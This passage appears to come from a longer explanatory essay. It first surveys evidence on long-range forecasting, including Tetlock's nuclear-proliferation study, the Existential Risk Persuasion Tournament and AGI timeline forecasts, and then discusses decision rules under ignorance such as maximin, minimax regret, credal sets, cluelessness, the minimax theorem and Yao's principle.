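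Tetlock had collected a few forecasts that avoid most of these problems. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely it was that, within 5, 10 and 25 years, various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with at least one test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the chances of 40 possible secessions and border changes. By 2022 he could score them all. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, but left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was obvious. The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts.

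| | New nuclear powers | Border changes and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that happened | 12% | 23% |
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always predict that share | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts on the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Experts and non-experts both did better than someone who used the true overall frequency as the forecast for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. On nuclear weapons, experts gave an average chance of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

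Over all three horizons, the two groups were about equally well calibrated on nuclear weapons, but the experts were better at picking out the dangerous cases, with a resolution of 0.046 against the non-experts' 0.023. On borders, the experts' resolution was slightly lower, at 0.033 against 0.038.

One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might be enough to reproduce such forecasts: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or outside pressure could make it stop.

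The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Only those three countries became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' advantage depends heavily on them. The significance test counts each country at each horizon as a separate observation, although someone who is right about Pakistan at 10 years will probably be right about it at 25. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

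Participants also tended to underestimate how risk accumulates. If the chance of an event in the first five years is 10% and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most participants who estimated a chance of 10% or more for the first five years gave lower estimates for the longer periods than this formula implies.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. For the next 25 years, experts on proliferation gave an average of 11% and the others 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. But if a nuclear war had begun in the first ten years, the experts' Brier score would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk may have been 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of avoiding nuclear war for all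 25 years.

For the full century to 2097, the experts gave 40% and the others 42%. Relying on the better forecasters would therefore have barely changed the century-long estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Estimating the chance of human extinction is harder still. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022) warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to it, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find earlier events that can stand in for the long-run outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock and Karger work, tried to address these problems by asking people with different views to persuade one another.

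The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and 89 experts, most of whom had studied a relevant danger such as nuclear war, pandemics or AI. They gave forecasts, explained them in writing, read one another's explanations and could then revise their numbers. FRI tried bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

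The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert in the relevant field put it at 6%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 9% and 20%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that "extinction" included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

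The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who rated the risk from AI higher also tended to rate the risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons higher. A single cause, such as more war between great powers, could raise all three risks. But the pattern would also appear if some people were more inclined than others to expect disaster.

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as ideal Bayesians. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they would not soon face an embarrassing result. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and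 overestimated how worried everyone else was.

Participants had more ordinary explanations. In comments on FRI's announcement, some said they had waited a week or more for replies, had forgotten the arguments by then, and had read notes that others wrote in a hurry. One wanted live conversations to find the underlying disagreements. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organizers had spread the discussion across too many questions. He also said he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

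The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider extinction an urgent problem. The experts' median of 6% is therefore poor evidence of what specialists in general believe.

A later Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. An outsider who needs one probability for a decision has to choose between these estimates or combine them.

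Both groups' numbers may be imprecise. Karger, FRI's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. In FRI's surveys, the public gave drastically lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages, and the same might have happened with the tournament's participants. One FRI employee expected a smaller effect on them, since the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but this can't be confirmed from surveys of the public.

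FRI also hopes to find substitutes for accuracy that can be measured before 2100. One candidate is how well people predict other participants' forecasts. The participants who did this best gave lower probabilities for every danger. But someone can predict other people's forecasts well and still share all of their mistakes.

### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well overall, but both had underestimated AI progress. The next table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

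| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% chance will sometimes happen, so no single row proves that anyone was wrong. The consistent direction of the errors is stronger evidence, though the four results aren't independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

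Forecasters overestimated progress in green technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Companies removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Correcting for the AI results by predicting faster progress in every technology would have made these forecasts worse.

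Individual participants did much better than educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. On such questions a person can do little better than extend the trend, even if the future is fairly predictable.

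Combining forecasts helped more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, whereas the best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The combined forecasts may have beaten the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend. Averaging also helped in the 25-year study, most of all at the longest horizon. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, so it can't remove an error that most people share, such as underestimating AI.

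### Dates for AGI

Forecasters have since tried to predict when AGI will arrive. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel gave 2050 as the date, and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

Those dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median probability for this was 80%, with AGI counted as having arrived if most of the panel would agree that it had. Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does arrive, gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. A headline reading "Experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050" would overstate that person's view.

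Even so, the panel may be too cautious. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, FRI says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament erred in the same direction. Such underestimation is better evidence about future benchmark scores than about AGI under that definition, which requires reliable work in every such occupation.

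The forecasting website Metaculus gives earlier dates. In July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Metaculus and FRI use different definitions and get answers from different people, so the roughly 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 doesn't measure disagreement about the same event.

The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the same profession answers. In AI Impacts' surveys, AI researchers gave dates decades later for the full automation of labour than for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, though such machines could presumably do every job. A planner who used one of these dates without knowing about the other would be far too confident in it.

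Superforecasters do not always predict the slowest AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes an FRI report in which superforecasters, experts and members of the public predicted when AI systems would make better forecasts than a group of superforecasters had made in 2024. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

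### From short horizons to long ones

The Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved short-range questions and their estimates of various long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had shared a view about the distant future, that might have been a reason to adopt it.

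This is weak evidence that no connection exists. Most participants had similar accuracy, and many of the questions gave a skilled forecaster little chance to stand out, so a modest connection would have been hard to detect. FRI can test this again after 2030, when the next set of questions closes. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

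The best evidence that skill carries over comes from the 25-year study, but only within a subject. Proliferation experts did better than non-experts at 5 years and still did better at 25, presumably because the reasons why states seek nuclear weapons changed slowly. Specialists in borders had no advantage at either horizon. So a good record on next year's elections is little reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk. A good record on AI benchmarks may be a reason to trust the same person about the next few years of AI research, provided that the same causes continue to drive progress. (Even that record would say little about an adversary who can choose the cases in which the forecasts fail.)

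Inaccurate forecasts can still be useful, though sceptics about long-range forecasting often treat them as worthless. The experts who gave 72% and 9% in the proliferation study missed many individual cases, but a government with limited resources for inspections would have done much better with their forecasts than without them. The AI forecasts of 2022 were too low, and a reader who knows this can correct for some of the error. Estimates of extinction by 2100, by contrast, can't yet be checked against outcomes, so nobody can show that the 6% was too high, that the 1% was too low, or that either number contains any information.

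## Choosing without a single prior

A society that distrusts every estimate of a long-run risk still has to choose. Take the release decision from the first section, and let q be the probability that the technology is dangerous. The expected values are then

release now: 100 × (1 − q) − 300 × q = 100 − 400q

release in stages: 70 × (1 − q) − 60 × q = 70 − 130q

abandon: 0.

Immediate release is best if q is below 1/9 (about 11%), staged release is best if q is between 1/9 and 7/13 (about 54%), and abandonment is best above that. The society may therefore not need an exact figure. Forecasters who put the danger at 15% and 50% can agree on staged release. But if one forecaster says 8% and another says 14%, the first will favor immediate release and the second staged release.

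### Four rules for complete ignorance

In the mid-twentieth century, several theorists proposed rules for people who can't say even roughly where q lies. The next table gives the numbers that three of these rules use.

| | Worst result | Largest regret | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | −300 | 300 | −100 |
| Release in stages | −60 | 60 | 5 |
| Abandon | 0 | 100 | 0 |

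The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst result is best. Under maximin, the society abandons the technology.

Minimax regret, which Rennels and colleagues applied to climate policy, picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Sinn (1980) credits the rule to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage. If the technology is harmless, immediate release is best, and staged release falls short of it by 30 and abandonment by 100. If the technology is dangerous, abandonment is best, and staged release falls short of it by 60 and immediate release by 300. The rule picks staged release because its largest shortfall is 60, compared with 100 for abandonment and 300 for immediate release.

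The Laplace rule uses the principle of indifference to set q at 1/2 and then maximizes expected utility. It also selects staged release, but by only 5 points over abandonment.

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between hope and fear. The chooser picks an optimism weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each act as

α × (best result) + (1 − α) × (worst result).

Staged release ranks above abandonment once α exceeds 6/13, and immediate release ranks first once α exceeds 8/9. These are the earlier crossing points subtracted from 1, because both kinds of release do best when the technology is harmless. But α describes the chooser's temperament, and evidence about the technology has no bearing on it. It can't be read as a probability in general, because if the society could also build shelters that help only in the dangerous state, the same α would multiply the dangerous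 result for shelters and the harmless result for release.

### Objections to the rules

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked John Rawls for building a theory of justice on maximin. He imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst result of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so a follower of maximin must refuse it, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the job is. By the same reasoning, the society should abandon its technology even if q is one in a billion, giving up almost 100 points to avoid an expected loss of less than a millionth of a point.

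A defender of maximin can answer that anyone who knows that q is one in a billion isn't ignorant and should use the number. This answers the flight example, since airlines have accident records. But the society then needs a threshold of knowledge above which it drops maximin, and a small amount of evidence might change its choice abruptly. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but he thought it did so only when the act it recommends has nearly as much expected utility as the best act.

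The maximin choice can also change because of things that have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose an ally promises help worth 300 points if the technology proves dangerous, whatever the society decides. The worst results become 0 for immediate release, 70 for staged release and 0 for abandonment, so the maximin choice changes to staged release. Regrets stay the same because they depend only on differences between acts within a state, and the promise adds the same amount to every act.

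Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose an engineer proposes a reckless version of the technology that yields 380 if harmless and −2,000 if dangerous. In the harmless state, the regret is now 280 for immediate release, 310 for staged release and 380 for abandonment. Across both states, the largest regret is 300 for immediate release, 310 for staged release, 380 for abandonment and 2,000 for the reckless version. The society therefore switches from staged to immediate release, even though it has no intention of accepting the engineer's proposal.

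The new proposal is arguably relevant to regret because it shows the society what it might be missing. But if it counts, whoever draws up the list of options can influence the decision by adding ones that nobody will pick.

The Laplace rule relies on the principle of indifference, so its results depend on how people divide the states. Splitting danger into accidents and misuse raises q to 2/3, which lowers the expected value of staged release from 5 to about −17, and the rule then recommends abandonment.

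Hurwicz's rule ignores everything between an act's best and worst results. Given 100 states, an act that yields 100 in 99 states and 0 in one gets the same score as an act that yields 100 in one state and 0 in 99. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains that Hurwicz derived this property from axioms that look harmless. One is that it shouldn't matter which states receive which results. Another is that merging two states shouldn't change the ranking of acts if each act has the same result in both.

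### Why no rule escapes

In *Games Against Nature* (1951, republished 1954), John Milnor tested such rules against a list of axioms and found that no possible rule could satisfy them all. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves a similar result with very small numbers.

| | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
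| Act B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Act C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When we compare only A and B, we can treat 2a and 2b as one state. A then yields 2 in state 1 and 1 in the combined state, while B yields 1 and 2. Someone who has no reason to think either state more likely should find the two acts equally good. If dividing a state makes no difference, they are still equally good in the full table. C is B with the results in states 1 and 2b swapped, so B and C are equally good as well. A and C must then be equally good, even though C is better than A in state 2a and no worse in any other state.

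Anyone who thinks C is better has to give up one of the other steps. Followers of the Laplace rule let the ranking depend on how the states are divided. Followers of maximin and Hurwicz's rule accept the absurd conclusion that A and C are equally good, because the two have the same best and worst results. Minimax regret can also rank such a pair as equal, and it also violates the proof's assumption that adding a third option doesn't change how the first two compare.

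Gustafsson concludes that the usual objection to the Laplace rule, that it is sensitive to how states are divided, applies to every plausible rule and so gives no special reason to reject Laplace. He doesn't claim to know the right division, though, and without one the rule gives no definite advice. In lecture slides from TU Delft (2010), the author also concludes that all the criteria have failings, but favours Laplace's because he cares most about the axiom that the regret criterion violates.

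A reader of the essay on Hurwicz suggested a simpler diagnosis, that people who refuse to assign probabilities have no principled way to decide how much the middle cases count and so shouldn't expect to find an adequate rule. This is a serious problem for anyone who is completely ignorant, but most people know at least a little.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who worked at RAND, described an urn whose odds are only partly known. It holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball, and each of the following bets pays £100 if it wins.

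| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Preferring bet 1 means treating black as less likely than one in three, but preferring bet 4 means treating red or yellow as less likely than two in three, which makes black more likely than one in three. These preferences also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with the same extra prize for yellow. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself was among the people who chose this way and, after reflection, wanted to stand by their choices.

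Savage's defenders can call this a mistake, like an optical illusion that persists after someone has measured the lines. Their one good argument is that a person who may bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to choose the colour, and then wins with a probability of exactly one third, whatever the mixture. So she has no reason to pay extra for a bet on red. But bet 2 doesn't offer a choice of colour, nor can a society deciding whether to release a technology choose which outcome to bet on.

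### Sets of probabilities

A credal set represents this kind of partial knowledge as the set of all probability distributions that the evidence leaves open. For Ellsberg's urn, it includes every chance of black from 0 to 2/3. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that people who satisfy a weakened version of the usual axioms, and who dislike ambiguity, choose as if they found each act's lowest expected utility over such a set and picked the act for which this is highest. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. In Ellsberg's case, the lowest expected winnings for the four bets are about £33, £0, £33 and £67, which matches the common preferences.

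Suppose experts on the technology give estimates of q from 0.02 to 0.30, and the society has no reason to trust any one of them more than the others.

| | Expected value if q = 0.02 | Expected value if q = 0.30 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 92 | −20 | −20 |
| Release in stages | 67.4 | 31 | 31 |
| Abandon | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule therefore selects staged release. It is equivalent to ordinary expected utility when the set contains a single probability, and to maximin when the set contains every probability from 0 to 1. Harsanyi's objection no longer holds, because a society whose highest estimate is one in a billion will release the technology at once.

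Only the upper limit matters in this decision, because danger makes both kinds of release worse. A society that follows the rule makes the same choice as one that is sure q is 0.30. (The next section discusses this link between guarantees and pessimistic priors.) One expert who says 60% would lower the lowest value of staged release to −8 and make the society abandon the technology, no matter how many colleagues say 2%. So people will argue about whose estimates belong in the set instead of which probability is right.

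A more permissive rule allows any act that is best under at least one distribution in the set. For values of q from 0.02 to 0.30, it allows immediate release and staged release but not abandonment, which would be best only if q were above 7/13. The society could then choose between the two on other grounds, such as which is easier to reverse. The permissive rule leaves the choice open where the evidence doesn't settle it, whereas maxmin expected utility adds a policy of caution that doesn't come from the evidence. But the permissive rule gives no advice to a society that wants to know whether to use safeguards.

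Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses a slightly weaker requirement, the maximality rule, which forbids an act only if some single alternative has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. It differs from the permissive rule if we add a lightly regulated release that yields 80 if the technology is harmless and −160 if it is dangerous. This option beats immediate release only if q is above 1/8, and it beats staged release only if q is below 1/11, so it is never the best act. But no single alternative beats it under every distribution in the set, so maximality allows it while the permissive rule excludes it. Mogensen counts this as a drawback of maximality.

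### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that no rule for using credal sets is acceptable. He begins with a case that seems to favour them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to believe that a reasonable person must have an exact credence that the next object will be toothpaste, and giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest.

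Elga then offers two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. The person knows both are coming, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

Rejecting both bets means turning down a certain $5. A person with a single credence in H never rejects both, since she accepts A if her credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But for someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good under some of her distributions and bad under others, so the permissive rule allows her to reject A and then B.

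Elga considers several ways to repair this. The agent could price every bet at the midpoint of her range, 45%. But if her evidence doesn't justify an exact credence, it is odd for it to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. She could also narrow her range when she acts, so that refusing A commits her to thinking H likely. But then her own choice would give her a reason to believe H, as if putting on a raincoat were a reason to expect rain.

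She could also plan ahead and resolve to accept B if she rejects A. Elga objects that when she is offered B, accepting it will have the same consequences whether or not somebody offered her A earlier. Since she cares only about money, he thinks the earlier offer can't affect what it is rational for her to do.

Some defenders of credal sets accept the result. Elga reports that Isaac Levi, one of the first philosophers to develop credal sets, thought a person had no duty to use the same distribution for choices on two occasions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires over a sequence of choices, and that a person with imprecise credences can choose reasonably. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga's case is inadequate.

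Maxmin expected utility handles the example better than the permissive rule does, provided that the person looks ahead and counts her total winnings. If she has accepted A, she will accept B too, because the two together guarantee her $5, while rejecting B leaves her with an expected result that could be as low as −$5. If she has rejected A, the expected value of B could be as low as −$7.50, so she will reject B too and end with nothing. She foresees this, so she accepts A and then B. She misses out on the $5 only if she judges each bet on its own. Governments often judge projects one at a time, so a ministry could turn down one project that pays off only if a technology is dangerous and another that pays off only if it is harmless, even though the two together are certain to make a profit.

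### When information makes things vaguer

Looking ahead doesn't help with dilation, a puzzle that the statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed in 1993. Suppose a person's credence that a fair coin landed heads is exactly 50%, and her credences in the same claim H range from 10% to 80%. A friend who knows whether H is true looks at the coin and reports "match" if it shows heads and H is true, or if it shows tails and H is false. Otherwise the friend reports "mismatch". After "match", the coin shows heads exactly when H is true, so the probability of heads becomes 10% to 80%. After "mismatch", it becomes 20% to 90%. The person knows in advance that her precise credence in heads will spread into a range whatever her friend reports.

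Before the report, a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails is worth $2.50 to her. After either report, the bet's lowest expected value is negative (−$7.50 for "match" and −$5 for "mismatch"), and under maxmin expected utility she would turn it down. So she should be willing to pay her friend to keep quiet. For a person with a single prior, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

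James Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, answers that the vaguer credence is the right one. After the report, a bet on the coin amounts to a bet for or against H, and she knows very little about H. This seems reasonable as an account of belief, but she still won't carry out the plan "take the bet whatever he tells me", which was worth $2.50 under every distribution in her set. She could avoid this loss by binding herself to the plan, but Elga would object that she has no reason to keep to it once she has heard the report.

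### Cluelessness

Philosophers have applied credal sets to a broader worry about the future. In 2000 James Lenman argued that people who judge acts by their consequences have almost no idea which acts are best, because most consequences lie far in the future. Mogensen repeats one priest's story about another, Johann Kühberger, who as a boy supposedly saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

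In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves rejects two easy answers to the problem of unforeseeable effects: that they die away over time, and that they cancel out. Helping an old woman across a road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day, and everything that child does is then partly an effect of the help. As for cancelling out, Greaves points out that the size of the sum of many independent effects tends to grow with their number. If an act has 10,000 such effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the net result will on average be about 80 away from zero, much larger than the small benefit to the old woman.

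But the effects can cancel in expectation even if they don't cancel in fact. Nobody has more reason to think that helping her leads to the better child than that refusing does. If the two are equally likely, the unforeseeable effects add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the help is still worth giving. Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference, but Greaves thinks the principle is much less troublesome in cases like this, where each hypothesis has a mirror image.

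Greaves finds a real problem in what she calls complex cluelessness, where people have reasons on both sides and can't tell how to weigh them. Mogensen describes her example of charities that distribute bed nets against malaria. Saving children might make the future population larger, or smaller if parents then choose to have fewer children. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be better. Privately funded nets may also affect how local governments develop. These possibilities aren't symmetric, so indifference doesn't apply. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that Greaves can separate the simple cases from the complex ones, and argues that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

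Mogensen argues that such evidence calls for a credal set, and then applies the maximality rule to a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation supplies bed nets and saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give one seriously ill child a special experience. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a donation for nets does 10 units more good in the near future, and that its long-run effects range from 50 units worse to 50 units better than those of the other donation, depending on the distribution. The overall advantage of nets then ranges from −40 to +60, so a person who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either charity.

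Finding the charities incomparable is different from finding them equally good. If the near-term advantage rose to 11 units, it would break a tie, but the range would only move to between −39 and +61, so the charities would still be incomparable. Maxmin expected utility would always rank them, but the ranking would depend on whichever long-run prediction in the set is worst for each charity.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) extends the argument to possibilities that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni argues that people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so they can't list them and assign probabilities. The release table would then be missing an unknown number of columns. He proposes an expected value that allows for these unknown futures, and argues that it is too imprecise to rank strategies by their total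 consequences.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out, because each newly discovered effect gives people some information about those still undiscovered, and these clues conflict with no clear balance. Critics have answered that cluelessness then makes no difference, because if no act is better than another, a person loses nothing by doing what she would have done anyway. But someone who has given up on ranking total consequences might turn to other values, such as honesty or loyalty, which could favour a different act.

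### The reply from precise credences

*Solving the moral cluelessness problem with Bayesian joint probability distributions* presents the orthodox answer, which is to estimate each link in the chain, including the chance that short-run changes in fertility affect long-run fertility, and calculate an expected value. Different people may reach different conclusions, but each has a reason to act. Carr (2020) points out that precise credences come with well-understood rules for coherence, learning and choice. Elga's bets and dilation show how hard it has been to find equally good rules for sets of probabilities.

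In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) suggests that these cases feel so different from ordinary uncertainty because they involve fragile credences, meaning ones that further evidence or thought could easily change. Someone might estimate that nets are 10 units better and expect a year's research to move that figure by 50 in either direction. This gives her a strong reason to do the research if there is time, but doesn't justify ignoring her current estimate if there isn't. A coherent person expects her future estimate, on average, to equal her current one, because if she expected it to fall, she should have lowered it already.

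Fragility explains the discomfort well, but the explanation depends on her having a justified starting figure of 10. A second person with the same evidence might start at −10 and fund the other charity. Elga can allow for this, since he requires a rational person to have exact credences but doesn't say that the evidence permits only one set of them. Someone looking for a reason to prefer nets may find this answer no less arbitrary than a coin toss. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that indeterminate beliefs can be a rational alternative to picking one figure.

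The limits of a credal set can be just as arbitrary. If the long-run effects in the charity example ran from −9 to +9 instead of −50 to +50, nets would be better under every distribution and the cluelessness would disappear. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have defended longtermism by arguing that no plausible amount of imprecision would overturn their case. DiGiovanni thinks the range should be far wider, and there is no agreed method for measuring it.

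## Where guarantees and probabilities meet

A society that follows maximin often makes the same choices as a forecaster with a particular prior would, even though maximin doesn't use probabilities. John von Neumann proved the theorem behind this in 1928, while studying games.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose Anna and Ben each place a coin heads up or tails up. Anna wins £1 if the coins match, and Ben wins £1 if they differ. Whoever has to place a coin first, where the other can see it, loses. But if Anna tosses her coin and Ben has to place his before it lands, she breaks even on average whatever he does, even if he knows her method. Ben can protect himself in the same way, so once both players can randomize, neither gains by knowing the other's method.

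Von Neumann proved that this is true of every game in which two players each have a finite number of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. A "mixture" here is a set of probabilities with which a player picks each option. Then

max over Anna's mixtures of (her average winnings against Ben's best reply) = min over Ben's mixtures of (her average winnings from her best reply).

The left side can't exceed the right, because Anna can't do better when Ben replies to her than when she replies to him. The hard part of the proof is showing that the two sides are equal.

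In the 1940s Abraham Wald applied the minimax theorem to statistics by treating the unknown state of the world as a move by an opponent, "nature". A randomized strategy for nature is a probability distribution over states, or a prior. Nature's best strategy is the least favourable prior, under which the best act's expected result is as low as possible. If there are finitely many acts and states and the chooser may randomize, the choice with the best worst case is also a best choice for someone who holds that prior.

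In the release decision, where q is the probability of danger, the expected value of the best act falls from 100 at q = 0 to 0 at q = 7/13 and stays at 0 for every higher q. Every q from 7/13 upwards is therefore least favourable, and abandonment is a best choice at each of these values. Abandonment is also the maximin choice, and it guarantees the same value of 0.

Randomizing can reduce the largest average regret. Staged release on its own has a largest regret of 60. Suppose the society instead stages the release with probability p and otherwise abandons the technology. Its average regret is then 30p + 100(1 − p) if the technology is harmless and 60p if it is dangerous. These are equal when p is 10/13, which lowers the largest average regret to about 46.2.

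No other mixture has a lower worst case. A forecaster with q = 7/13 expects a regret of about 46.2 from staged release, 46.2 from abandonment and 162 from immediate release. Any mixture of the three therefore has an expected regret of at least about 46.2, so its regret must be at least that high in one of the two states.

The regret of 46.2 is an average over a lottery that the society would hold only once. After the draw, the actual regret could be as high as 60 or 100. A forecaster with q = 7/13 gains nothing from the lottery, since she considers staged release and abandonment equally good.

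### Yao's principle

In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao applied von Neumann's theorem to algorithms. In his game, one player picks a program and tries to minimize the number of steps it takes, while the other picks an input and tries to maximize that number. A mixture of programs is a randomized program, and a mixture of inputs is a probability distribution over inputs. The theorem then implies that the best randomized program's average running time on its worst input equals the best non-random program's average running time on the hardest distribution of inputs.

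Suppose somebody has hidden a key in one of 100 drawers. A person who always searches in the same order may have to open all 100. Someone who searches in a random order opens 50.5 on average, wherever the key is. No method can average fewer than 50.5 for every hiding place, because if the key is equally likely to be in any drawer, every fixed order takes at least 50.5 drawers on average, and so does every mixture of orders.

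For sorting, the hardest distribution makes every order of the list equally likely. Each comparison of two items has only two results, so a program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons on average to identify which of the n! possible orders the list is in. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons. By Yao's principle, every randomized program that sorts by comparisons has some list on which it averages at least that many. Quicksort with random pivots averages fewer than 28 million on any list, at most about 50% above the limit.

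Computer scientists can use the hardest distribution in this way without believing that real inputs follow it.

### Hidden priors

A Bayesian might infer that a society that abandons the technology puts the chance of danger at 7/13 or more. A society with that belief would accept an even-money bet on danger. But a society that follows maximin would refuse both that bet and the opposite one, because either could lose.

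A belief about whether a technology is dangerous also shouldn't depend on how good the safeguards are. Suppose engineers improve the safeguards, so that the society loses 10 points instead of 60 from the staged release of a dangerous technology. The matching priors change, even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

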